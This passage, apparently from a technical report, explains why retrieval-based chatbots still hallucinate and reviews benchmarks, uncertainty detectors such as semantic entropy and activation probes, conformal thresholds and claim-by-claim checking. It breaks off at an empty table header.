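The document may be missing. If nobody added the 2026 handbook to the collection, the best match is the 2022 edition, which says one month. The chatbot will answer "one month" and cite that edition correctly, and neither a better search nor a better model would change this.

The search may also find the wrong passage. The handbook has a second table, for the notice the company must give its staff, with almost the same wording. Splitting the handbook into passages may also have separated the right table from its heading, leaving numbers with no sign of whose notice they describe.

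Even with the right passage in the prompt, the model can misread it, for instance by using the row for people with less than two years' service. The Turkish news outlet TRT Haber reported a real case from the summer of 2026, when Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested five chatbots. One question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of the year. On 4 August Gemini answered 12,210. Full Fact worked out that this was the total up to 1 August, 14,526, minus the 2,316 arrivals in July. The subtraction is right, but the result includes the people who arrived on 1 August.

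Finally, the citation may not support the sentence. The chatbot might correctly say "three months" but cite the section on how to write a resignation letter. Or it might cite the right table but add that the company usually agrees to a shorter period, which the table doesn't mention. A reader who sees one citation after both statements will assume that it covers both.

Small failure rates add up along the pipeline. If each of the four steps works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all four work in 0.95⁴, or about 81%, of cases. Developers can find the weak step by recording each answer and checking whether the right passage was in the collection, whether it reached the prompt, and whether the answer agrees with it. The repair depends on the step. Adding a missing document is easy, but developers may need to replace a model that misreads tables.

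### When the passages do not contain the answer

When a search fails, the model can avoid a false answer by abstaining. *Sufficient Context* (2024) provides a useful way to study this. The paper calls context sufficient if the documents in the prompt are enough to infer the answer. A language model can judge this from the question and the documents, without knowing the correct answer. The paper also uses a language model to classify each reply as correct, an abstention or a hallucination.

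With both labels, a developer can tell a failure to read from a failure to search. Let S stand for sufficient context. Then

P(wrong) = P(S) · P(wrong | S) + P(not S) · P(wrong | not S)

In a hypothetical system, the search finds sufficient context for 85% of questions, and the model answers 5% of those wrongly. It answers half of the remaining 15% wrongly. The total error rate is 0.85 × 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.5, or about 12%, and nearly two thirds of the errors come from the questions without sufficient context. If the model abstained more often and answered only 10% of those questions wrongly, the total would fall to about 6% without any improvement in the search.

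Sufficient context can be false, as with the 2022 handbook, which is enough to infer an answer of one month. A model with insufficient context may also give a right answer from memory. A general assistant might reasonably answer from memory if it marks the answer as unsourced, but a chatbot for staff rules shouldn't, because the employee has no way to check it.

Some current models handle a missing answer well. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench* asked models 204 questions about a figure that was not in the long document they had been given, and measured how often they resisted making up evidence. In the August 2026 results, Claude Fable 5 scored 100% when set up to work as an agent, GPT-5.5 scored 98.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 81.4%, so it invented evidence nearly one time in five. A high score is useful only if the model also finds figures that are in the document.

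A search that returns conflicting or irrelevant pages is harder to handle than one that returns nothing, because the model has to decide which pages to rely on. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that lead to such searches. On its hardest set, strong models that don't reason before answering, such as GPT-4.1, got almost no questions right. The researchers were looking for questions that defeat such models, so the near-zero score is little evidence of how often an ordinary search goes this badly.

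### How much web search helps

*HalluHard* (2026) provides the clearest comparison of the same models with and without search. The benchmark has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. Each opening question has two follow-ups, and the model must cite a source for its factual claims.

To limit the cost, the researchers used 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields and sampled five claims from each reply, giving up to 1,500 claims per model and field. An automatic judge searches the web for the cited source, opens the full text, including PDFs, and decides whether it supports the claim. The hallucination rate in these fields is the share of sampled claims that fail this check. In programming, it is the share of 600 replies that contain a hallucinated installation step, import or function call. The judge is itself a retrieval pipeline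 that ends in a language model, so it can make the errors described above.

| Hallucination rate (%) | GPT-5.2, thinking | GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

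Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. The size of these reductions is more informative than the rates themselves, because the questions are deliberately hard and both models have since had successors. Users of today's assistants should not expect a 30% rate on everyday questions.

The rate rose with search in two cells of the table, GPT-5.2 on law and Opus 4.5 on programming. Each number is based on at most 1,500 claims or 600 replies, so differences of two or three points could easily be chance. It is safer to conclude only that search did not help there, which is still surprising for law, where the cases are public documents.

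For the research questions, the paper separates reference failures, where the cited source is wrong or doesn't exist, from content failures, where the source doesn't support the claim. The two overlap, because an invented paper can't support anything. The last column gives the total rate minus the reference failures, which is a rough figure for claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

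| Research questions (% of claims) | Reference failure | Content failure | Real source, no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | ≈47 |
| GPT-5.2, thinking, with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | ≈46 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | ≈45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | ≈23 |

Search removed most of the invented references for both models, but for GPT-5.2 it hardly changed the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. These errors are harder to notice than invented references, which a reader can catch by searching for the paper. A real paper on the right topic looks convincing until someone reads it.

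*HalluHard* offers a plausible reason for the gap between the two models. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they found, so they had to cite details of papers without the full text. GPT-5.2 retrieved research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic pages. Part of Claude's lead may therefore come from choosing sources that are easier to open, and a researcher might not consider an encyclopedia article a good substitute for the paper.

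More reasoning can also help. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 without search had a rate of 46.4% when it did not reason before answering and 25.7% at its highest reasoning setting, which is lower than either model's rate with search at default settings. But GPT-5.2 did worse at the medium setting than at the low one, and Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% at every setting. More reasoning also led to longer replies with more references, each of which could be wrong.

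Errors carry over within a conversation because the model's earlier replies are part of the text it works from. Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first reply reappeared later. The hallucination rate tended to rise from turn to turn in the fields that required citations, but it fell in programming, where the follow-up questions were usually narrower than the first request. A system that searches again at each turn and checks old references before reusing them should do better than one that relies on the conversation so far.

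In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers asked models 350 short questions, some about invented artworks and papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as papers with fewer than 50 citations. Models tended to abstain on the invented items and guess about the obscure ones. The suggested explanation is that an obscure paper leaves some traces in the training data, enough to prompt a guess. If so, a model that searches only when it finds nothing in memory will skip the search in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

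Google's FACTS benchmark also has tests with and without search. According to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 73.2% with search and 30.6% without it. The two tests use different questions, so the gap between the scores does not measure what search adds.

### Legal research tools in 2024

Legal research companies were among the first to market retrieval as a cure for hallucination. Casetext wrote of "eliminating" hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" legal citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2024). They preregistered the study, committing publicly to a method before they collected the results, which makes it hard to pick favourable questions afterwards.

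In tests, Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis and two tools from Thomson Reuters, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. GPT-4, a general chatbot, did worse, so retrieval helped. But it did not eliminate hallucination, which matters particularly in a profession where some lawyers have filed invented cases in court.

A promise about citations can be literally true and still mislead. If a tool links only to cases in its own database, every case it cites exists. But a cited case may have been overruled, concern a different point of law, or contradict the sentence that cites it. The same difference between references and content appears in the research questions above.

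These rates describe products from 2024 and may not apply to what the companies sell now. *HalluHard* took 200 of its 250 legal questions from the Stanford study, but it is not a retest, because it used general assistants with ordinary web search instead of the specialist tools and counted claims rather than answers.

### News and public information

Retrieval is difficult for news because the right document may be only an hour old, and many wrong ones may be older and better known. In December 2024 the BBC gave ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity access to its website and asked them questions about the news. Tech.co's *Study* reports that BBC journalists found "significant issues of some form" in 51% of the answers. The journalists also assessed impartiality and how the answers represented the BBC's reporting, so the 51% is not a hallucination rate.

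The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, followed this with a much larger study. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 media organisations in 18 countries assessed the same four assistants in 14 languages. They concluded that the assistants routinely misrepresented the news in every language and country and on every platform they tested. The BBC's result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to English or to one newsroom. However, the assessors worked for organisations that compete with chatbots for an audience, so studies by others are valuable.

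Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study in which Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. Most of the failures must therefore have been about bias or sources rather than facts.

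The 36% is a share of whole answers, so it can be high even when most claims are right. If an answer makes ten claims and each has an independent 4% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%. The error rate per claim is more relevant to a reader who relies on a single fact, while an editor who wants to publish the whole answer should look at the rate per answer.

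Full Fact's 2026 test shows how chatbots' answers change over time. For ten weeks from mid-July, researchers put the same 22 questions to Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok every day, for a total of about 7,700 answers. One question was whether voters need identification. TRT Haber reports that the chatbots were usually right and resisted well-established misinformation, but it gives no overall error rate.

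The errors it describes are mostly outdated answers. On 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Several chatbots gave the weekly allowance for asylum seekers as £8.86, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Various models were asked when England last won a major football trophy, and they gave the right year, 2025, on some days and 2022 on others. A user who asked once would have had no sign that the answer varied. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, said that chatbots gave right and outdated answers in the same confident tone, and he urged companies to make their models check live, authoritative sources for facts that change.

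### Outdated, false and planted sources

An article from 2023 that gives 2022 as the year of England's last trophy was correct when it was written but is now out of date. Nothing in the text would reveal this to a model, or to a program that compares the answer with the source. The consumer organisation Which? found several such errors when it tested chatbots on money questions. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT recommended a pensions service that no longer exists. The chatbots had a similar problem with place, tending to give American information unless the question mentioned the UK.

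Dates help only if the system stores and uses them. It can remove an old handbook when a new edition arrives, put today's date in the prompt and show the source's date beside the answer. It can also rank recent pages higher, but recency alone is a crude rule. Someone completing a late tax return for 2023 needs the 2023 rates. For laws, prices and official rates, the dates they start and stop applying are more useful than the page's publication date.

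Other documents were false from the start. In a separate trial that began in February 2026, Full Fact asked several Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT about doubtful claims just before it published its own articles on them. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged the mayor of London, one Gemini model correctly said that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in the city's affairs, citing fake news articles that may well have supported the claim.

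NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims spreading online and found that the chatbots repeated them more than 28% of the time. Ten claims is a small sample, and NewsGuard chose the topics because falsehoods about them were circulating, so the result is not an error rate for news in general.

Some people publish false pages to get them into search results and chatbots' answers. If one author puts the same story on a dozen sites, the system may retrieve five passages that agree, but their agreement isn't the evidence it would normally be, because they all have the same origin. The risk is greatest for obscure subjects and very recent events, where there are few accurate pages to retrieve instead. Citation checks don't catch this, since a faithful summary of a false page agrees with its source.

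The main defence is to choose the sources. A company can limit retrieval to its own approved documents, and a health service can limit it to published guidelines. On the open web, a system can prefer official statistics and established publishers, and count copies of one story as a single source. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes an experiment in which researchers gave models summaries of articles by PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. Accuracy rose by 233% on average, to more than three times its previous level, while ordinary web search performed less well. The comparison somewhat favours the curated collection, because a summary of a fact-check usually states the verdict. The experiment shows how much retrieval can help when a reliable collection contains the answer.

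A short list of trusted sources won't cover many questions, and it won't yet cover a rumour that started this morning. In Full Fact's trial, the researchers repeated each question after publishing their article. All the models that had accepted a fake picture of an aeroplane window corrected themselves once the fact-check was online. Other answers did not improve, and the charity lists five errors that persisted. Grok corrected one false statement about Zohran Mamdani and then claimed that he was not the mayor of New York. Until a reliable source exists, the best a model can do is say that it cannot confirm the claim.

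The charity counted 39 major errors in five months, but without the number of questions we can't calculate an error rate. Google objected that the trial used outdated models through a channel for developers, and OpenAI made a similar point about the channel. Both objections limit what the trial shows about the apps most people use. Google also said that when it repeated the test, its website "consistently debunked" the same claims, but by then the search could find Full Fact's articles.

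## Estimating uncertainty and setting a threshold

A chatbot needs some sign that an answer is doubtful before it can say that it cannot confirm the answer. Several methods score a model's uncertainty using the model alone, without documents or a search engine. The system can then withhold any answer with a poor score.

The score that takes the least computation uses the probabilities the model already computes for its tokens. If the tokens in an answer had low probabilities, the model could easily have produced something else, but the difference might only have been in the wording. For example, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still divide its probability between "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Another method is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the reply "True" as a confidence score.

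### Semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a paper in *Nature*, measure uncertainty over meanings instead of words. Their method has three steps:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times, with enough randomness in the sampling for the answers to vary.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model compares them and puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question.
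3. Compute the entropy over the groups, a standard measure of how spread out a set of probabilities is.

The formula is

SE = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

where p(c) is the probability of group c and the sum runs over all the groups. The full version of the method works out p(c) from the model's token probabilities. A simpler version, for models that don't reveal these, uses the share of the ten answers that fall in each group. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two perform about equally well.

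Suppose a model gives someone's birthday as 3 July seven times, 15 June twice and 1 January once. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the entropy is 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy of ten answers ranges from 0, when they all agree, to ln 10, or about 2.30, when they all differ.

The grouping step can separate answers that are compatible. Farquhar and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some of its answers gave the date as 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

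The original tests of semantic entropy used six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and five sets of questions, including trivia, biomedicine and simple arithmetic problems. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.79. Entropy computed from token probabilities scored 0.69, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.70. The models are now several generations old, and their answers were only one sentence long.

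Longer answers are harder to check for consistency, because two biographies of the same person can differ simply by covering different parts of a life. Farquhar and colleagues therefore had a model extract 150 claims from biographies by GPT-4 and write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times, and the entropy over the new answers and the original claim measured their consistency. This worked better than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was true, but it takes a lot of computation. With two questions per claim, an answer containing 20 claims would need 120 further answers.

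Later results have been mixed. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested semantic entropy on short answers from two small models and found average AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.71. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) adapted it to long answers from two Llama 3 models and found AUROCs of about 0.71 on general factual questions and between 0.60 and 0.65 on health questions. Some of that drop may come from the adaptation, but semantic entropy is better suited to short answers than to long medical ones.

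### Probes that read the model's activations

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each token it processes. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to estimate whether the text is false. It doesn't need repeated sampling, so it can flag a doubtful name while the model is still generating the answer.

Obeso and colleagues trained probes to detect invented entities, such as people, dates and citations. They had models write long, detailed answers on subjects including biology and famous court cases. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity and labelled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted both unsupported and unverifiable entities as hallucinations, so they may have treated some obscure but real entities as invented in the training data.

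For each token, the basic probe computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations from a layer near the end of the model, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the last two digits are wrong, so averaging over the whole phrase would weaken the signal.

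A stronger version also trains adapters, which are small additions to the model's own layers. Because adapters can change the model's answers as well as the probe's scores, the researchers penalised departures from the original model's output. They found that this kept the model's general performance almost unchanged and reduced detection only slightly.

| AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B | Semantic entropy | Basic probe | Probe with adapters |
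|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long health answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The health and mathematics questions came from collections that the researchers had not used for training, and the mathematics answers contain no names or dates of the kind the probes learned to flag. The probes therefore appear to have learned something more general than a list of suspicious names. This is encouraging, because trained detectors often do badly on unfamiliar questions. Farquhar and colleagues, for example, tried a classifier that read activations, and it performed worse when the test questions came from a different set than the training questions. Training data probably matters a great deal. Obeso and colleagues found that probes trained on long answers worked almost as well on short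 answers as probes trained on short answers, but probes trained only on short answers did much worse on long ones.

Even an AUROC of 0.90 leaves many errors. At a threshold where the best probe wrongly flagged 10% of the real entities in long factual answers, it caught 72% of the invented ones. Suppose an answer names 100 entities, 20 of them invented. The probe would catch about 14 of the invented ones, miss about 6, and wrongly flag 8 real ones. These figures also depend on Claude's labels, which contained errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a test with planted errors, the labelling process found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

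Probes of this kind can also miss false statements about real things. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" names a real person and a real city, and only the relation between them is wrong.

Users of most commercial chatbots can't access the model's activations, but they could pass a chatbot's answer through an open model that has a probe. In tests on five open models, a probe's AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04 when it was applied to another model's text. All the probes did worse on text from larger models, possibly because a small model doesn't encode some of the facts that a larger one gets right. The largest model in the study had 70 billion parameters, so it isn't clear how well this method would work on answers from today's leading systems.

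A theoretical result also supports training on errors as well as correct statements. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that a detector trained only on correct examples must solve a problem known to be very hard in general, while one also trained on labelled errors can eventually succeed. The result concerns whether a model hallucinates at all, given enough examples, so it doesn't establish how accurately a practical probe could judge a single answer.

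### Errors that the model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong birthday in all ten samples, the semantic entropy is zero, as it would be if the answer were right. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which they designed for errors that change from one sample to the next, does not help when a model has learned a common misconception and repeats it.

An inequality in Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *HalluGuard*, makes the problem precise. Represent the meaning of each answer as a vector. Let u* be the correct answer, u the answer the model gave, and E[u] the average of all the answers it might give. Then

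‖u* − u‖ ≤ ‖u* − E[u]‖ + ‖u − E[u]‖

The left side is the error. The first term on the right is the distance from the truth to the model's average answer, and the second is the distance from that average to this particular answer. Repeated sampling reveals only the second. If a town has 60,000 people and a model gives its population as 39,000, 40,000 and 41,000, the answers are within 1,000 of their average, but the average is 20,000 too low. Zeng and colleagues attribute the first term to flawed training data and the second to unstable reasoning. This division seems too neat, because a model can also make the same reasoning mistake every time.

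In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) studied how often errors persist when two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, are asked again about factual questions they had answered wrongly. The researchers varied the wording, instructions and sampling settings. When the instructions called for an answer, the models got 62% of these questions right at least once. On 36%, the models were wrong every time and never expressed doubt.

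The researchers then told the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share of questions on which the models were always wrong and never expressed doubt fell to 4%, because they now admitted uncertainty at least once on most of the others. This instruction is easy to add, but the remaining errors were hard to detect. Seven uncertainty-based detectors missed half of them on average, compared with 36% of the errors that a change of wording or settings could correct. The figure of one half is a rough estimate, because the detectors varied widely and 4% is a small group.

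Detectors that read the model's activations (probes) did better on the persistent errors than those that relied on its wording or on agreement between samples. Combining a probe with repeated sampling may therefore be worthwhile. Kim and colleagues use the word "confabulation" for persistent errors, while Farquhar and colleagues use it for errors that vary between samples.

Repeated errors matter most where people treat an uncertainty score as a safety check. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes semantic entropy as "readily usable as a safety gate in clinical workflows". The article recommends several layers of protection, and semantic entropy could be a useful one. But semantic entropy alone would let through a wrong dose that the model gives every time.

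### How researchers have scored the detectors

To test a detector, researchers have to know which answers are wrong. Labelling thousands of answers by hand is slow, so many studies have used a program that compares each answer with a short reference answer. A common choice is ROUGE-L, which measures how many words the two share in the same order. Studies often count an answer as a hallucination if its score is below 0.3.

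This rule can fail on very simple answers. Suppose the reference is "Paris" and the model answers "The capital of France is Paris". One of the answer's six words matches, so precision is 1/6, and the reference's only word is present, so recall is 1. The score is 2 × (1/6 × 1) / (1/6 + 1), or 0.29, so the correct answer counts as a hallucination. If the reference is "1 October 1998" and the model answers "1 October 1989", two of the three words match, so the score is 0.67 and the wrong date counts as correct.

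*The Illusion of Progress* compared this rule with human judgments of 200 answers. People judged only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked as hallucinations to be wrong, compared with 74% of those that GPT-4o mini marked. The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these percentages exaggerate how often ROUGE fails on ordinary answers.

Some detectors scored much worse with better labels. On one set of questions, a score computed from token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.85 with ROUGE labels and 0.58 with the judge's labels. The paper calls this a fall of 45.9%, but it divides by the new value. Relative to the original value, the fall is 31%. Semantic entropy's AUROC fell less. Its original result also did not depend on ROUGE, since Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 compare each sentence-length answer with the expected one.

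The same study found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones. The average length of the sampled answers, used alone as a detector, had AUROCs of 0.72 and 0.71 on the two models. Semantic entropy scored 0.77 and 0.73 under the same conditions, a small improvement for the work of comparing meanings. But a detector that relies on length would be easy to fool and would penalise a model for giving a full explanation.

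Kim and colleagues also found that the seven detectors gave their highest average scores to questions on which the model had expressed uncertainty, and lower scores to confident errors. If a test counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, a detector gets credit for flagging replies that readers can already see are uncertain. *The Illusion of Progress* counts refusals as hallucinations, so even its corrected results may overstate how well some detectors work. Of the 24 researchers who answered a survey by Kim and colleagues, 23 thought hallucination should be kept separate from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 had separated them in their own work.

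If a language model replaces ROUGE as the judge of answers, its labels still depend on its instructions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic judges with human labels for 900 answers. One prompt told the judge to check whether the reference supported the answer, and another told it to look for contradictions and false details. Suppose a model is asked who wrote *Hamlet* and replies "William Shakespeare, in about 1600", while the reference answer is just "Shakespeare". The date is reasonable but the reference doesn't support it, so the judge could reject the answer under the first prompt and accept it under the second.

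The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two people labelling the same answers reached 0.81. GPT-5.4's agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.02 to 0.31 with the first prompt and from 0.62 to 0.78 with the second. In the worst case, it marked 144 of 147 correct answers as hallucinations. Claude Opus 4.7 scored around 0.7 with either prompt. A strong model can therefore be a poor judge, and a published AUROC is hard to interpret unless researchers have checked a sample of the labels by hand.

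### Trading coverage for fewer errors

A semantic entropy of 0.80 does not translate directly into a probability of error. To choose a threshold, a developer needs a set of labelled questions like those users will ask. The table shows a hypothetical example in which the model answers 735 of 1,000 such questions correctly.

| Answer if entropy is | Right | Wrong | Coverage | Error rate of answers given | Right answers withheld |
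|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 475 | 25 | 50% | 5% | 35% |
| 0.6 or less | 625 | 75 | 70% | 11% | 15% |
| 1.2 or less | 715 | 185 | 90% | 21% | 3% |
| Any value | 735 | 265 | 100% | 27% | 0% |

Each stricter threshold lowers the error rate but withholds more correct answers. No threshold brings the error rate below 5%, because the model repeats 25 of its errors in all ten samples. A developer who needs an error rate of 1% would have to find another way to catch those errors.

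Obeso and colleagues tried this kind of selective answering on SimpleQA, using a probe that stopped the model and substituted "I don't know" when any token's score exceeded a threshold. Without the probe, Llama 3.3 70B attempted about 80% of the questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. A stricter threshold made the remaining answers more reliable, but the researchers concluded that reducing hallucinations meaningfully would mean losing about half of the correct answers, which they considered impractical for a real product. The loss is close to the one Yona and colleagues simulated.

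When an answer scores poorly, the system can withhold it, run a search, or ask the user to clarify the question. A loose threshold for triggering a search adds some delay and expense, but the user doesn't lose the correct answers it flags by mistake.

### Conformal methods

The error rates in the table describe one set of questions, and the rates on the next thousand could be higher. Conformal methods set the threshold to guarantee a target error rate on average, if future questions come from the same source as the labelled ones. Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied the idea to language models in 2024. Their method splits a long answer into claims and drops the least certain ones until the answer meets the target.

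Suppose a developer wants at most 10% of answers to contain a false claim. The developer collects 99 answers as calibration data, labels every claim as true or false, and gives each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score could be the share of other sampled answers that agree with the claim.

For each answer, let s be the score of its most confident false claim, or 0 if all its claims are true. Removing every claim with a score of s or lower would leave no false claims. If an answer has false claims scoring 0.60 and 0.35, for example, s is 0.60. The developer sorts the 99 values of s from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

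⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉ = ⌈100 × 0.9⌉ = 90

where n is the number of calibration answers, α is the target error rate, and the brackets mean rounding up. The 90th smallest value becomes the cut-off, and the system deletes every claim that scores no higher than this.

This works because a new answer's value of s, though unknown, can be ranked with those of the 99 calibration answers. If the new question comes from the same source as the others and there are no ties, its s is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking among the lowest 90. If it does, it is below the cut-off and the system deletes every false claim. Ties can only make the result safer.

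Suppose the cut-off is 0.82 and a new biography has five claims scoring 0.97, 0.91, 0.85, 0.74 and 0.40. The system keeps the first three and deletes the other two, either of which may be true. There is still up to a 10% chance that at least one of the remaining claims is false. This 10% limit applies to whole answers, so the share of individual claims that are false will normally be lower.

The 10% is also an average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. A particular set of 99 answers can give a cut-off that is too strict or too lenient, so the true error rate varies around 10% with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. More calibration data reduces this variation.

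### When the guarantee fails

The argument fails if users ask new kinds of question. A cut-off calibrated on biographies of film stars may be far too lenient for biographies of local politicians, because the model probably knows less about them. The same can happen when the news changes, or when the developer replaces the model but keeps the old cut-off. Regular checks on recent questions can reveal the problem, but the original guarantee does not apply in the meantime.

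The average error rate can also be acceptable when the system works badly for one group of users. Suppose 90% of questions are in English and 7% of the answers to those contain a false claim. The other 10% are in Welsh, and 37% of the answers to those contain one. The overall rate is 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 37%, or 10%, so the system would meet a 10% target despite its high error rate in Welsh. Developers can calibrate each group separately if they know which groups matter and have enough labelled answers for each.

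Even when the guarantee holds, the answers may be useless, because an answer with no claims contains no false claims and counts as a success. Empty answers are more likely when the model repeats its errors. If the score measures agreement between samples, a false claim that appears in every sample scores 1. If 10 of the 99 calibration answers contained such a claim, the 90th smallest value of s would be 1 and the system would delete every claim. A developer who reports a conformal error rate should therefore also report how many true claims the system keeps.

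The cut-off also depends on accurate labels. If a judge marks true additions as false, as GPT-5.4 did with the wrong prompt, the cut-off will be too high and the system will delete too much. If the judge misses false claims, the cut-off will be too low and the error rate will be higher than promised.

### A guarantee for each question

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, tries to avoid the problem of averages by testing each question separately. The system samples answers to the question one after another, and an automatic verifier marks each as valid or invalid. Let R be the unknown probability that an answer to this question is invalid, and R̂ the share of invalid answers among the n samples so far. The method computes a margin of error

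r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / δ) / 2n )

where δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is off by more than the margin at any point. The system can therefore check after every sample without weakening the guarantee. If R̂ + r is at or below the permitted error rate, it approves the question and returns the next answer. If R̂ − r is above that rate, it abstains. It also abstains if it reaches a maximum number of samples without a decision.

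The test used Llama 3.3 70B with a permitted error rate of 40%, a δ of 5% and at most 40 samples. The system approved all the easy questions, half of the medium ones and none of the hard ones, which included questions about future events. The verifier found no invalid answers among those the system returned. That is a good result, but a guarantee that allows up to 40% of answers to be wrong would be of little use to most people.

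The reported numbers of samples are also too low for the experiments to have followed the formula as printed. With these settings, the formula requires at least 17 valid answers in a row to approve a question, but easy questions took 9.3 samples on average. Rejecting a question requires at least 7 samples, but hard questions took 6.1 on average. The experiments are therefore weak evidence for the method.

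By the same formula, lowering the permitted error rate to 10% would require about 300 samples without a single invalid answer, and lowering it to 5% would require about 1,200. The samples must also be independent, so a model set to produce nearly the same text every time would not provide the evidence the formula assumes.

Unlike semantic entropy, this method can reject an error that the model repeats every time, provided the verifier recognises it. But a verifier that can recognise such errors could also check the answer the user is about to see, whereas Mohandas's procedure returns a new answer that the verifier has not examined.

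## Checking claims against evidence

Most systems that verify an answer split it into claims, which are single checkable statements, and look for evidence on each. They check whether the evidence supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't address it, and then correct, delete or flag the claims that fail.

A model might write, "Ada Lovelace, who was born in London in 1815 and died in 1862, disliked coffee." An encyclopedia article will support the place and year of birth, but it will contradict the year of death, which was 1852, and it probably won't mention coffee. The system can correct the year from the article, but it must delete the claim about coffee or mark it as unconfirmed. How strongly an omission counts against a claim depends on the source. An encyclopedia article would rarely omit a Nobel Prize, but it usually leaves out which drinks a person liked.

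A language model usually writes the corrected sentence, so a careful system checks that sentence too.

### From FActScore to current checkers

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this procedure to biographies of 183 people written by three AI systems of the time. Paid freelancers split each biography into claims and checked them against English Wikipedia. Whole sentences were too coarse a unit because the average ChatGPT sentence contained 4.4 claims, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. A biography's score is the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. The score therefore measures agreement with a chosen source, and a short, cautious biography can score well while leaving out most of the person's life.

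Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version that retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each claim. With the best variant for each system, the average score came within 2 percentage points of the human one. A close score doesn't show that the individual verdicts are accurate, because opposite errors cancel out. For example, a checker that wrongly rejects ten true claims and wrongly accepts ten false ones still produces the correct score.

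Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared checkers claim by claim in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from biographies, and their majority verdict served as the correct answer.

| Checker | Evidence | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
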